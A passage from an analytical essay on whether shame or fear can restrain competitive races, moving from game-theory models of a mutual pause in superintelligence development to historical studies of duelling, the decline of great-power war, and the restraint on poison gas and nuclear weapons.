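Here r is the risk from racing, e is the base of natural logarithms, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so the gap in value between total defeat and loss of control must be at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and total defeat. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.8. The threshold is higher for a state that is far behind, because racing is almost its only chance of winning.

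If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only once C reaches about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, therefore, both states would keep to a mutual pause but neither would pause alone. The game with stigma for haste against a careful rival has the same structure, except that disapproval, rather than fear of catastrophe, keeps the states to the pause. In both games, the states still need to trust each other.

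The model in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by Roussel and colleagues from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is optimistic about a pause. It assumes that someone still builds superintelligence in the end, with no risk at all. A pause that left some danger in place would be worth less. The model also treats the cost C as an objective number that is the same for both states, although Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the cost they perceive and may perceive it differently. They argue from open letters, polls and new safety institutes that the perceived cost has been rising, but governments can set up institutes and keep racing. They do not claim that the threshold has been crossed, and they say that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

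*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, players race however large the catastrophe, because a loss shared by everyone cancels out when each player compares its options. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a paused state that wins causes no disaster. If a rival will create the whole danger regardless, as in Grace's games, fear of catastrophe gives a state no reason to wait, and only a penalty on racing itself could change its choice.

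### Making restraint believable

A state that would pause if its rival did has to make that promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise by the United States not to use an overwhelming lead in AI to destroy its adversaries. The promise is meant to keep those adversaries from starting a war to prevent the lead. It restrains the winner and does not slow the race, but it also has to be believable.

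To make a promise believable, a state must stand to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A loss it suffers either way doesn't set it apart from an aggressive state, which would accept the same loss because it has even more to gain from being trusted. A public vow puts the state's reputation at risk if it breaks its word. An escrow also works, because a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them.

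If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, even an aggressive state will keep its promise, so the rival does not need to know whether it faces an aggressive state. A state that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty, but it gives up freedom of action and control over assets it may badly want. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such terms today.

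Reputation alone is probably too weak to hold a country to a promise of restraint. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominates the world can ignore foreign opinion, so the k in the first game would shrink as the country got close to winning. Leaders also change, and a rival may fear that a restrained government will later turn aggressive. If being crushed would be ten times as bad for the rival as fighting now, it will fight once it thinks the chance of this is above 10 per cent. A promise to develop AI slowly has the advantage that others might discover a breach while they still had the power to respond.

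### Where the penalty comes from

All these models take the penalty as given. Customers are one possible source. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), careless developers may be found out, and people then refuse to adopt their products. But Han and colleagues' results for short races barely change when exposure costs a developer a round's earnings. In their standard example, the prize is worth 100 per round and ordinary sales only 4. A firm that expects to win such a prize can afford a boycott, but it would find it harder to ignore losing staff or partners, because that would slow it down. The penalty k can also be negative if people admire the winner.

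Someone also has to punish developers who break their commitments. In the model with voluntary commitments, some developers keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. If enough do so, cheating becomes advantageous again. Han and colleagues show that an outside institution could punish cheats instead, but they leave the cost of running it for later work. It is not clear which institution would do this in a race between great powers.

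Disagreement about the risk may be the hardest problem. At a speed of 1.5 in Han and colleagues' model, someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should want developers left alone, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should want them restrained. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, and mention that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Using 5 per cent in their inequality, with evenly matched states and the other values unchanged, raises the threshold from about 1.6 to 2.9. The developers who know most about the risk also gain if others accept a low figure.

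## Historical cases: duelling and war between great powers

For about three centuries, a British gentleman who refused to fight a duel risked disgrace. By the 1850s, people instead disapproved of men who fought. Some scholars believe that war between great powers has lost its respectability in much the same way.

### Why men fought

A duel usually began with an insult, often an accusation of lying. The insulted man demanded an apology through a friend, his "second", and issued a challenge if none came. Many men fought reluctantly. On the eve of the duel that killed him, a Colonel Thomas wrote that almost anyone could find the physical courage to fight, but few had the moral courage to "stem the tide of public scorn". An MP read out his words in 1844, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

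Each man might have preferred a world without duels, but a man who refused alone lost his standing, and an officer could lose his career. In 1818 a court-martial tried a lieutenant colonel of the Royal Marines for neglecting "to demand the honourable adjustment of a quarrel", as another MP recalled in Hansard. Competitors in a race similarly can't safely stop alone. But duelling, like footbinding, was easier to end than an arms race, because a man gained nothing by continuing to challenge people after other gentlemen had stopped.

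### How the duel ended in Britain

The arguments against duelling were as old as the custom. In his lecture *The Life of Honor*, Appiah (2012) notes that the Catholic Church condemned duelling in 1563, that the law forbade it, and that Enlightenment critics thought it absurd because the result had nothing to do with who was in the right. Duelling still became more common around 1800, when officers returning from the wars with France brought home the army's ideas of honour.

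The law failed to stop duelling partly because it was so harsh. Killing a man in a duel was murder, which carried the death penalty, so juries were unwilling to convict. Mr Turner, the MP who quoted Colonel Thomas, counted 172 duels in the reign of George III, with 91 deaths and two executions. In 1841 the House of Lords tried Lord Cardigan for wounding an opponent and acquitted him on a technicality. The historian Charles Oman explains that the charge named a Captain Harvey Tuckett, and the prosecution had not proved that he was the same person as Captain James Garnett Harvey Tuckett.

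In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel on Battersea Fields with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him in print of secretly promoting Catholicism. Wellington missed, perhaps deliberately, and Winchilsea fired into the air and apologised. According to Appiah's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010), the duke then touched two fingers to his hat, wished everyone good morning and rode away. Inside Story's review of Appiah's book describes how cartoonists mocked the affair, and some critics felt the duke should have treated the insult with contempt.

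Duelling also spread down the social scale. Francis Bacon, who prosecuted duellists as attorney general, predicted in 1614 that gentlemen would give it up once barber-surgeons and butchers took to it. In 1859 the Liberal politician Richard Cobden said that the upper classes had come to find duelling disgraceful after some linen drapers' assistants went out one Sunday morning to fight duels. Cobden was hostile to the aristocracy and was telling a funny story, so his account is not strong evidence of what changed their minds.

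Neither mockery nor imitation worked quickly. Turner counted four duels in 1838 and four in 1839, compared with an average of slightly fewer than three a year under George III. The comparison is rough, since duellists met in secret and the population had grown, but it does not suggest that duelling was already dying out.

The decisive years seem to have been 1843 and 1844. In July 1843 a Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel Fawcett, in a duel. The next month, an anti-duelling association that had worked discreetly for almost a year held its first public meeting and asked the Queen to condemn the practice, as The Spectator reported. Lord Robert Grosvenor told the meeting that if men of honour "resolved to stand by each other", the supposed need to duel would disappear, according to Masonic Periodicals' *Masonic Chit-Chat*. The anti-footbinding pledges that Mackie describes relied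 on the same reasoning. The association's 349 members included 13 admirals and 31 noblemen, whose courage or rank few would question. But Turner had spoken to twenty MPs who did not know that the association existed, so it can hardly have changed what most gentlemen expected of each other.

The government refused Fawcett's widow a pension and removed Munro from his post. Lord Howick protested in the Commons that this was unjust, because the army had practically forced officers to fight. Sir Henry Hardinge, the minister responsible, answered that under the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, an officer could already be dismissed for sending a challenge and incurred no disgrace by refusing one. But in the same speech, reported in Hansard, he described an officer whom a court-martial had dismissed in 1843 for letting someone call him a liar and a scoundrel. Hardinge insisted that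 the man should have asked for an inquiry. Despite the official assurances, officers who refused to fight still risked disgrace, and Howick called this sort of answer an evasion because everyone knew that an insulted officer was expected to fight.

In 1844 the army revised the Articles, again banning challenges and declaring that honourable men apologise for insults and accept apologies. The navy adopted the same ban. History Answers' *England's Last Duel* notes that the army rejected Prince Albert's proposal for a "court of honour" to settle quarrels. The threat to widows' pensions may have mattered more than the wording of the Articles. An officer who refused to fight could now be protecting his wife's income, so his refusal no longer looked simply like fear. One of Turner's correspondents expected this effect and doubted that any officer would risk his widow's pension out of revenge.

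The last known duel between two Englishmen in England took place in 1852, after an election dispute in Canterbury. The opponents and their seconds had to share the only cab at the station, and *The Times* made fun of them. The expectation that a man would answer an insult with a challenge lasted somewhat longer in the army. In 1862 a colonel tried to drive a Captain Robertson out of his regiment because he had not challenged a man who threatened to horsewhip him. A court-martial acquitted Robertson, and many newspapers took his side.

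### Honour or usefulness

Appiah argues that duelling declined because it stopped bringing honour. Businessmen and officials were displacing the aristocracy, and they disliked a privilege that placed gentlemen above the law. Once shop assistants could duel, duelling no longer set gentlemen apart. A critic in The New York Review of Books agreed that changes in social class were essential but saw no reason to treat moral argument as irrelevant. Evangelicals had been making the moral case against duelling for decades, and many of the newly influential people were evangelicals.

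In *The Duel of Honor*, the economists Allen and Reed (2006) instead explain duelling as a screening device. Governments at the time filled high offices through patronage, and patrons could not easily tell who was reliable. A man who had invested heavily in his connections and reputation would risk his life to keep them, while a man who had not would decline to fight. On this account, duelling lost its purpose when governments began to appoint officials on merit. The timing fits Britain poorly, since open examinations became the normal route into the civil service there only in 1870, after duelling had died out.

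In *The Deadliest of Games*, Kingston and Wright (2010) argue that men duelled to protect their credit. Lenders who could not inspect a borrower's accounts relied on his reputation, so a landowner who was called a liar might have to repay all his debts at once. They observe that duelling flourished where lending was personal, as in the American South, and faded where banks took over, as in the North. They guess that about half of duellists died.

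The South is the best place to test these theories. Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023), in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor*, identified 56 United States senators who took part in at least one affair of honour, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated duelling. Only three of them died in a duel, and one estimate from the period put the risk of death at 1 in 14. Among duels with known causes in two newspapers of the early 1860s, about 6 per cent were over money and more than a third were over politics. Ahn and his co-authors found no evidence that men commonly duelled over unpaid debts, and no case in which a duel led to a patronage appointment. Wartime newspapers are a narrow sample, but the results count against both economic theories, at least for the South.

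Ahn and colleagues think the duel discouraged slander in places where courts were weak. Their model requires a moderate risk of death, because nobody fears a harmless duel and few people would issue a challenge that meant near-certain death. At least five duels involving senators took place in every decade from 1800 to 1860, and none took place in the 1860s. Ahn and colleagues attribute this sudden end to stronger courts and government after the Civil War. But the war also killed about 13 per cent of white Confederate males aged 10 to 44 and ended slavery, on which the planters' position rested, so the collapse of the planters as a ruling class could explain the end of duelling equally well.

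If duels did discourage insults, ending them should have led to more insults. There is slight evidence that this happened in Britain. An article in Dickens Journals Online mentions a belief that coarse bullying among officers had increased since 1844.

In continental Europe, duelling survived until the First World War. German officers could lose their commissions for refusing a challenge, so the norm still favoured duelling. In France, middle-class journalists and politicians took up duelling with enthusiasm under the Third Republic. This is a problem for Bacon's prediction, because the custom spread down the social scale and flourished. The outcome may have depended on what the duel stood for, since the British middle class saw it as a privilege to abolish, while French republicans saw it as one to share.

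The economic accounts and Appiah's overlap. A screening device fails when people it should exclude can pass, and an economist might describe Cobden's linen drapers as an example. But the usefulness of duelling does not by itself explain why Wellington's critics thought fighting was beneath him. Disapproval seems to have helped end duelling in Britain, aided by a change in who held power and a financial penalty that gave officers a respectable reason to refuse a challenge.

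### From duelling to war

In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), John Mueller argues that war between developed countries has gone from normal to unthinkable, as duelling and slavery did. By unthinkable he means that the idea no longer occurs to leaders, rather than that they consider it and reject it. Before 1914 many respected Europeans praised war as noble or healthy, and only a small peace movement disagreed. After the First World War that movement's view became the common one. Mueller blames the Second World War in Europe largely on Hitler and thinks it would not have happened without him.

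The obvious rival explanation for the absence of war between great powers is nuclear deterrence. Mueller replies that the memory of the world wars was enough to deter them. He argues that a fall from the fiftieth floor is worse than one from the fifth, but sensible people avoid both. The United States and the Soviet Union are a poor test of his claim because both had nuclear weapons for almost the entire Cold War. France and Germany stopped preparing to fight each other before France had a bomb, which supports Mueller's view, although both soon depended on American protection. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every war. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

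The comparison with duelling also has a weakness, because states have no court that can enforce its judgments on a great power. Gentlemen who gave up duelling could sue instead, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the end of the Southern duel to courts replacing it.

### Outlawing conquest

In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro give law a larger role. They argue that until the 1920s, war was a lawful way to settle a dispute. A state that won territory gained legal title to it, treaties signed under threat of force were valid, and a neutral country that imposed sanctions on an aggressor broke its legal duties. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. When Japan seized Manchuria three years later, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, refused to recognise the conquest. In a race,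 a policy like non-recognition would reduce the winner's prize rather than add a penalty.

By Hathaway and Shapiro's count, a state's annual chance of suffering a conquest fell from 1.33 per cent before the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 to 0.17 per cent after 1948. The comparison leaves out the twenty years in between, and the pact did not prevent the Second World War. By 1948 there was also a United Nations, a dominant United States and an atomic bomb, so the figures cannot show which of these mattered. Governments' responses to particular conquests are better evidence. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three recovered their independence in 1991.

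Conquest has also changed form. Dan Altman, a political scientist, found in a 2020 article in *International Organization* that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but that states kept seizing small pieces of territory, usually hoping the victim would not fight for them. A norm against conquest might explain this pattern, but so might caution.

### Has war declined at all?

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, doubted there was a decline in war to explain. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that conflicts between states started more often during the Cold War than before it, and that the rate fell only when the Cold War ended. He found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow into enormous ones. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar result in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). Very large wars are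 so rare and irregular that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

Mueller's claim is narrower, because it concerns only wars between great powers, and a rough calculation supports it better. Great powers fought each other in about seven wars between 1815 and 1945, or one every 19 years. If such wars broke out at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years to 2026 would be between 1 and 2 per cent. But seven wars are very few to estimate a rate from, and a gap looks more remarkable when it was chosen for its length. American and Chinese troops also fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so Mueller's record is unbroken only if China was not yet a great power. Even if such wars did become less likely, that would not show whether shame or fear was the cause.

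### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged the broader hope that developed countries had stopped thinking of war as an option. It did not refute Mueller's claim about great powers, since NATO members sent weapons but no troops. President Biden explained that a direct clash with Russia would mean a third world war. His explanation could reflect either fear of nuclear weapons or a belief that such a war was unthinkable. Fear seems much more likely, because officials constantly discussed the risk of escalation, which they would have little reason to do if war with Russia were unthinkable to them.

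The evidence on conquest is mixed. Russia claimed to be acting in self-defence in Ukraine and held referendums in the regions it annexed, so it evidently thought taking land needed an excuse. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5. Western governments imposed heavy sanctions, but China and India continued to buy Russian oil, and Russia kept most of the territory.

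Since 2025 the dispute has been about whether other governments will accept Russia's conquests in Ukraine. The United States voted with Russia that February against a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine, and an American peace plan in November proposed to recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian. The United States had already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. Tanisha Fazal, who studies how states disappear, warned in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that a settlement in Ukraine could make conquest normal again. Hathaway and Shapiro, in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), feared that the rules against force were collapsing. If conquest is unprofitable because other states refuse to recognise it, a powerful state that does recognise it may damage the norm more than the invader did.

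## Archival studies: poison gas and nuclear weapons

Historians can sometimes tell whether shame or fear restrained a government by reading the minutes, memoranda and diaries its officials wrote while they were deciding. These record which options the officials raised, how they argued about them and why they dropped them. Most of this research concerns poison gas, which the main armies of the Second World War stockpiled, and nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945.

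Private records are more informative than speeches because they show officials trying to persuade colleagues rather than the public. Memoirs and interviews are less reliable. As Tannenwald relates, Richard Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, publicly contradicted him. Governments also release papers slowly. In March 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told President Eisenhower that world opinion made it impossible to use the atomic bomb, and part of the sentence recording this remark stayed secret until December 1996. Most of the open archives are American or British, so historians know much less about what leaders in Moscow or Beijing said in private.

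### How gas became a weapon apart

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a weapon. The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it. Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to agree, arguing that gas was no crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and leaving its crew to drown.

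On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany's defenders claimed that this did not violate the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned gas projectiles, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain replied with chlorine in September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

The Hague declaration had failed to prevent gas warfare, but Richard Price argues in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) that it still mattered. New weapons often cause outrage and then become ordinary, but gas was already forbidden when it appeared, so each use needed an excuse. After the war, diplomats treated the ban as settled law. The Treaty of Versailles referred to gas as prohibited when it forbade Germany to make any, and a treaty drafted in Washington in 1922 called gas "justly condemned".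 That treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines, but the drafters of the Geneva Protocol copied its wording three years later.

Price also credits the stigma partly to people who wanted to keep gas. American chemical companies and the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which were seeking tariffs and funding, told the public that gas could devastate whole cities. Their lobbying helped delay American ratification of the Geneva Protocol until 1975, but it also made people fear gas more than its record in the trenches justified.

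In Price's account, gas became a special category through a series of accidents, helped by the older prohibition on poison. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), reject two simpler explanations. The first is that armies gave up gas because it was useless, but military staffs often judged that it would help them. The second is the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that people have an inborn aversion to chemical weapons. Such an aversion would not explain why armies used so much gas between 1915 and 1918.

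The norm mainly protected people whom Europeans considered civilised. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions for the invasion, but it added none for the gas. European governments could treat the episode as a colonial matter that revealed little about how they would fight each other.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

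According to Price and Tannenwald, historians largely agree on three reasons why the main European powers did not use gas against each other in battle. Each side threatened to retaliate, governments and their publics found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were not prepared to use it.

There is good evidence that fear of retaliation contributed to restraint. Germany had nerve agents, which are far deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas, and the Allies did not. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, a German chemist, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but his advice gave Hitler a reason not to use nerve agents.

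British records show both moral and military objections to using gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He thought moral objections were absurd because everyone had used gas in the previous war, and he compared changing views of gas and bombing to changing fashions in skirts. The chiefs advised against gas because it probably would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not resist "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". His complaint suggests that the moral objection constrained him. But the chiefs' reasons were military, and he might have overruled the moral objection if they had supported him.

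Price and Tannenwald point out that fear of retaliation only partly explains why the two sides held back from using gas. Both sides also feared firebombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but that fear did not prevent either. Governments had singled out gas as a weapon an enemy must not use, so a threat to answer gas with gas had a clear meaning. Legal and moral opposition had also discouraged armies from making gas a standard weapon, which helps explain why they were unprepared to use it.

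The Pacific war is a better test, because Price and Tannenwald see no threat of Japanese retaliation and think gas would have been very effective against troops in caves and tunnels. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American leaders had reason to fear that using gas in Asia would provoke its use in Europe. On 29 May, after the surrender, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested trying gas on some outlying islands. According to a colleague's note of the meeting, he thought gas no less humane than flame-throwers and said that public opinion was a problem that could be dealt with. The war ended before anyone had to decide on his suggestion.

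### Gas, submarines and city bombing

Governments had also condemned unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of civilians. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, asks why restraint survived in only one of the three cases. Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, judges the strength of each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. He then compares this with the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, as its pre-war plans and training reveal them. For Britain and Germany, the comparison runs roughly as follows:

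| Practice | Rule in 1939 | Service culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | The Geneva Protocol banned its use | Both armies disliked gas and gave it little place in their plans | Neither side used it in battle |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | A 1936 protocol required attackers to get crews and passengers to safety first | Germany's navy valued submarines as raiders, while Britain's relied on battleships | Germany abandoned the rule within months, Britain in April 1940 |
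| Bombing cities | Draft rules of 1923 never took effect | Britain's air force was committed to strategic bombing, while Germany's mostly planned to support the army | Mutual restraint broke down from May 1940, with Britain taking the first major step |

The submarine rule was a stronger norm than the restraint on bombing, since it was precise and nearly fifty states, including Germany, had accepted it. It still collapsed first, so the strength of the norm did not decide the outcome. The culture of each military service better predicts the results, including which side broke each restraint. Retaliation alone does not explain the pattern either, because Britain kept restrictions on its own submarines for months after Germany began ignoring the rule.

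The comparison covers few cases, and the military usefulness of each weapon may explain some of them. Germany depended much less than Britain on overseas trade, so the British navy gave up little by sparing merchant ships. Military culture may also reflect the norm. If condemnation of gas made ambitious officers avoid the subject in the 1920s, an army's dislike of gas in 1939 resulted partly from the norm. In that case, Legro's finding is compatible with Price's account. A norm may have most of its effect years before a crisis, when an organisation decides what to buy and which skills to reward.

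### Nuclear weapons: Japan, 1945

In the first of the four American cases in Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), Japan in 1945, there was no taboo and no risk of nuclear retaliation, and the United States used the bomb. Officials had long assumed that they would use it on Germany as soon as it was ready, and when Germany surrendered they assumed the same about Japan. The few people with doubts had to justify them. Most of those in charge saw the new weapon as a continuation of the bombing they were already doing. Tannenwald gives estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 deaths from the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 and 70,000 to 80,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bomb's use.

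President Truman was less comfortable with using the atomic bomb than his public statements suggested. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

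### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Five years later, American leaders faced possible defeat in Korea. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but had little ability to attack the United States, and Truman's advisers believed it wanted to avoid a world war for the time being. Nuclear retaliation was therefore a remote danger, although the advisers still worried about escalation.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected on military grounds to using the atomic bomb in Korea. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that if the bomb failed to decide the battle, it would no longer frighten anyone. But a research group told General MacArthur, the commander in the field, that there were many large targets. Officers who favoured using the bomb were more likely to find targets than those who opposed it. Tannenwald suspects that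 reluctance to use the bomb shaped these military judgements, as well as the training and planning that would have made it easier to use.

A lack of targets explains one episode less well. General Vandenberg, the air force chief, dropped the largest conventional American bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely damaged it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam, but according to Dean Rusk, Truman refused to use one. But Truman did not rule out nuclear weapons altogether. In April 1951 General Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur, received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

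Foreign opinion also mattered. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that even if the bomb achieved no more than ordinary weapons, the world would react differently, because it saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference later that month that he was considering using it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Asian and African officials suggested that the United States would use the bomb against Asians but not against Europeans.

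The records of Eisenhower's administration are stronger evidence of a norm because he disliked it. In March 1953 he agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles complained of spending vast sums on weapons that the country could not use. Eisenhower was probably not bluffing, though he was known for it, because these were secret meetings with his own advisers, whom he was trying to win over. The minutes contain much more about public opinion than about Soviet retaliation.

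The norm delayed a decision to use the bomb, but might not have prevented one. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to use it if peace talks failed. American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions with mustard gas and then attack them with atomic weapons, which would have violated the norms against both weapons. A few weeks later, China accepted terms that ended the fighting.

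### Vietnam

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam by a country without nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. Officials worried more that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war. They disagreed about how likely this was, and the Joint Chiefs were more willing to take the risk.

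Many leading officials had by then decided against using nuclear weapons first. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1964 that he could not imagine considering them. In 1967 an official listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the last, creating a wasteland with small nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable". In 1968 General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington closed it down for fear of a leak.

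Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, met the same resistance. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal or conventional explosives at the enemy. The target would suffer only conventional damage, and in one version the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners still objected unanimously. Concern about fallout or harm to civilians in Vietnam does not easily explain their reaction, and the category of weapon seems to have mattered in itself.

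Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 Kissinger and a few colleagues planned Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald concludes that he probably did not think it wrong to use nuclear weapons, but knew that many others did. But the protesters opposed the whole war, so their influence on him is not specific evidence of a nuclear taboo.

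Whether nuclear weapons would have helped in Vietnam is disputed. Bundy thought that small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, perhaps with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. But in a secret 1967 study, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, four scientists advising the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson, estimated that replacing the bombing of North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year. They also warned that American bases would be vulnerable if an ally of the guerrillas gave them nuclear weapons in response.

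### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but American officials feared that it would use chemical or biological ones. President Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even against a chemical attack. He kept this secret, and James Baker, his secretary of state, deliberately let Iraq believe otherwise. American and allied ships in the area carried about a thousand nuclear weapons.

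When Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes". John Sununu, the president's chief of staff, reportedly said of using them, "we just don't do things like that". One army planner worried, more practically, that using "one of those stupid things" would lose the country the moral high ground. In Tannenwald's interpretation, American leaders had to consider the harm of breaking the norm, but the norm had also become part of how they saw their country.

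Powell's memoir also supports the sceptics. He had a small team study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops in the desert, and they found that seriously damaging just one dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He wrote that this confirmed any doubts he had about their practicality. The finding weakens Tannenwald's claim that a small bomb would have been useful. She concedes that the coalition did not need one, but replies that officials would not have treated nuclear weapons as a last resort without the existing stigma.

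### Where the taboo came from

Tannenwald traces the taboo to a worldwide protest movement, the politics of the Cold War and the efforts of countries without nuclear weapons. The movement grew in the 1950s, as people began to worry about radiation. The Soviet Union contributed by repeatedly proposing a ban on using nuclear weapons while building its own. In 1950 about 500 million people signed a communist-led organisation's petition for a ban. American officials dismissed such efforts as propaganda but felt obliged to join disarmament talks for the sake of appearances.

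Countries without nuclear weapons worked mainly through the United Nations, whose first General Assembly resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". The phrase came from a 1945 text by the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, who had mainly biological weapons in mind.

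The new category extended an existing norm to the bomb, which people had compared to gas from the start. In June 1945, Chicago scientists led by James Franck advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and hoped that public disapproval might make it unusable, like gas. After the war, General Groves, who had run the bomb project, tried to play down radiation sickness, apparently because it invited the comparison with gas. Truman gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs, which made them harder to treat as ordinary weapons.

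This history fits poorly with the theory that powerful states create the norms that suit them, because American governments opposed this norm for years. But the norm suited the Soviet Union, which had fewer bombs and more troops, so power politics still explains part of its spread.

### Taboo or tradition

T. V. Paul, who had used the word "taboo" in a 1995 article, offers the strongest rival to Tannenwald's account. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that "tradition" is more accurate. Leaders hold back mainly out of prudence, because using nuclear weapons would damage their country's reputation, set a dangerous precedent and encourage others to acquire them. Each year without use strengthens the expectation of restraint. But most nuclear states still plan for situations in which they would strike first, and people do not normally plan to break a true taboo.

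Tannenwald's cases support different explanations at different points. She accepts that deterrence best explains why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, and she chose her cases to exclude deterrence as an explanation. The argument that nuclear weapons were not useful fits the Gulf War best and explains some of Truman's caution in Korea. Paul's prudential tradition fits Eisenhower and Nixon, who wanted to use nuclear weapons or threaten to, and weighed the political consequences. The taboo best explains why some officials in the 1960s resisted even studying the use of nuclear weapons.

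Paul's account has difficulties too, since Tannenwald finds little sign in the Korean records that officials worried about setting a precedent. They worried instead about existing disapproval of the bomb, even if they did not share it. The concern for reputation that Paul describes is therefore evidence that disapproval restrains leaders. Paul and Tannenwald disagree more about how deeply leaders have accepted the norm, and so how likely they are to abandon it when the consequences change.

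Goddard and Larkin (2025) note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that recent studies distinguish two moral objections to nuclear weapons. Some people reject the weapons on principle, while others object to the mass killing of civilians. A small, accurate nuclear weapon would answer the second objection but not the first. Survey experiments have mostly found the public less inhibited about using nuclear weapons than the officials Tannenwald studied, though results from later versions cast doubt on this.

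### A taboo alongside an arms race

The taboo on using nuclear weapons did not stop the United States from building them. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while officials were beginning to complain of a taboo. Dulles noticed that the country was paying for weapons it could not use, but he wanted to remove the taboo rather than stop buying the weapons.

The nuclear taboo may have encouraged spending on weapons. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that a government might use its weapons. Tannenwald argues that as disapproval and fear of retaliation made nuclear threats less believable, strategists sought new weapons and plans to make those threats believable again. Presidents could approve these while privately intending never to use them, as McNamara and Rusk hoped.

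### The gas taboo from Iraq to Syria

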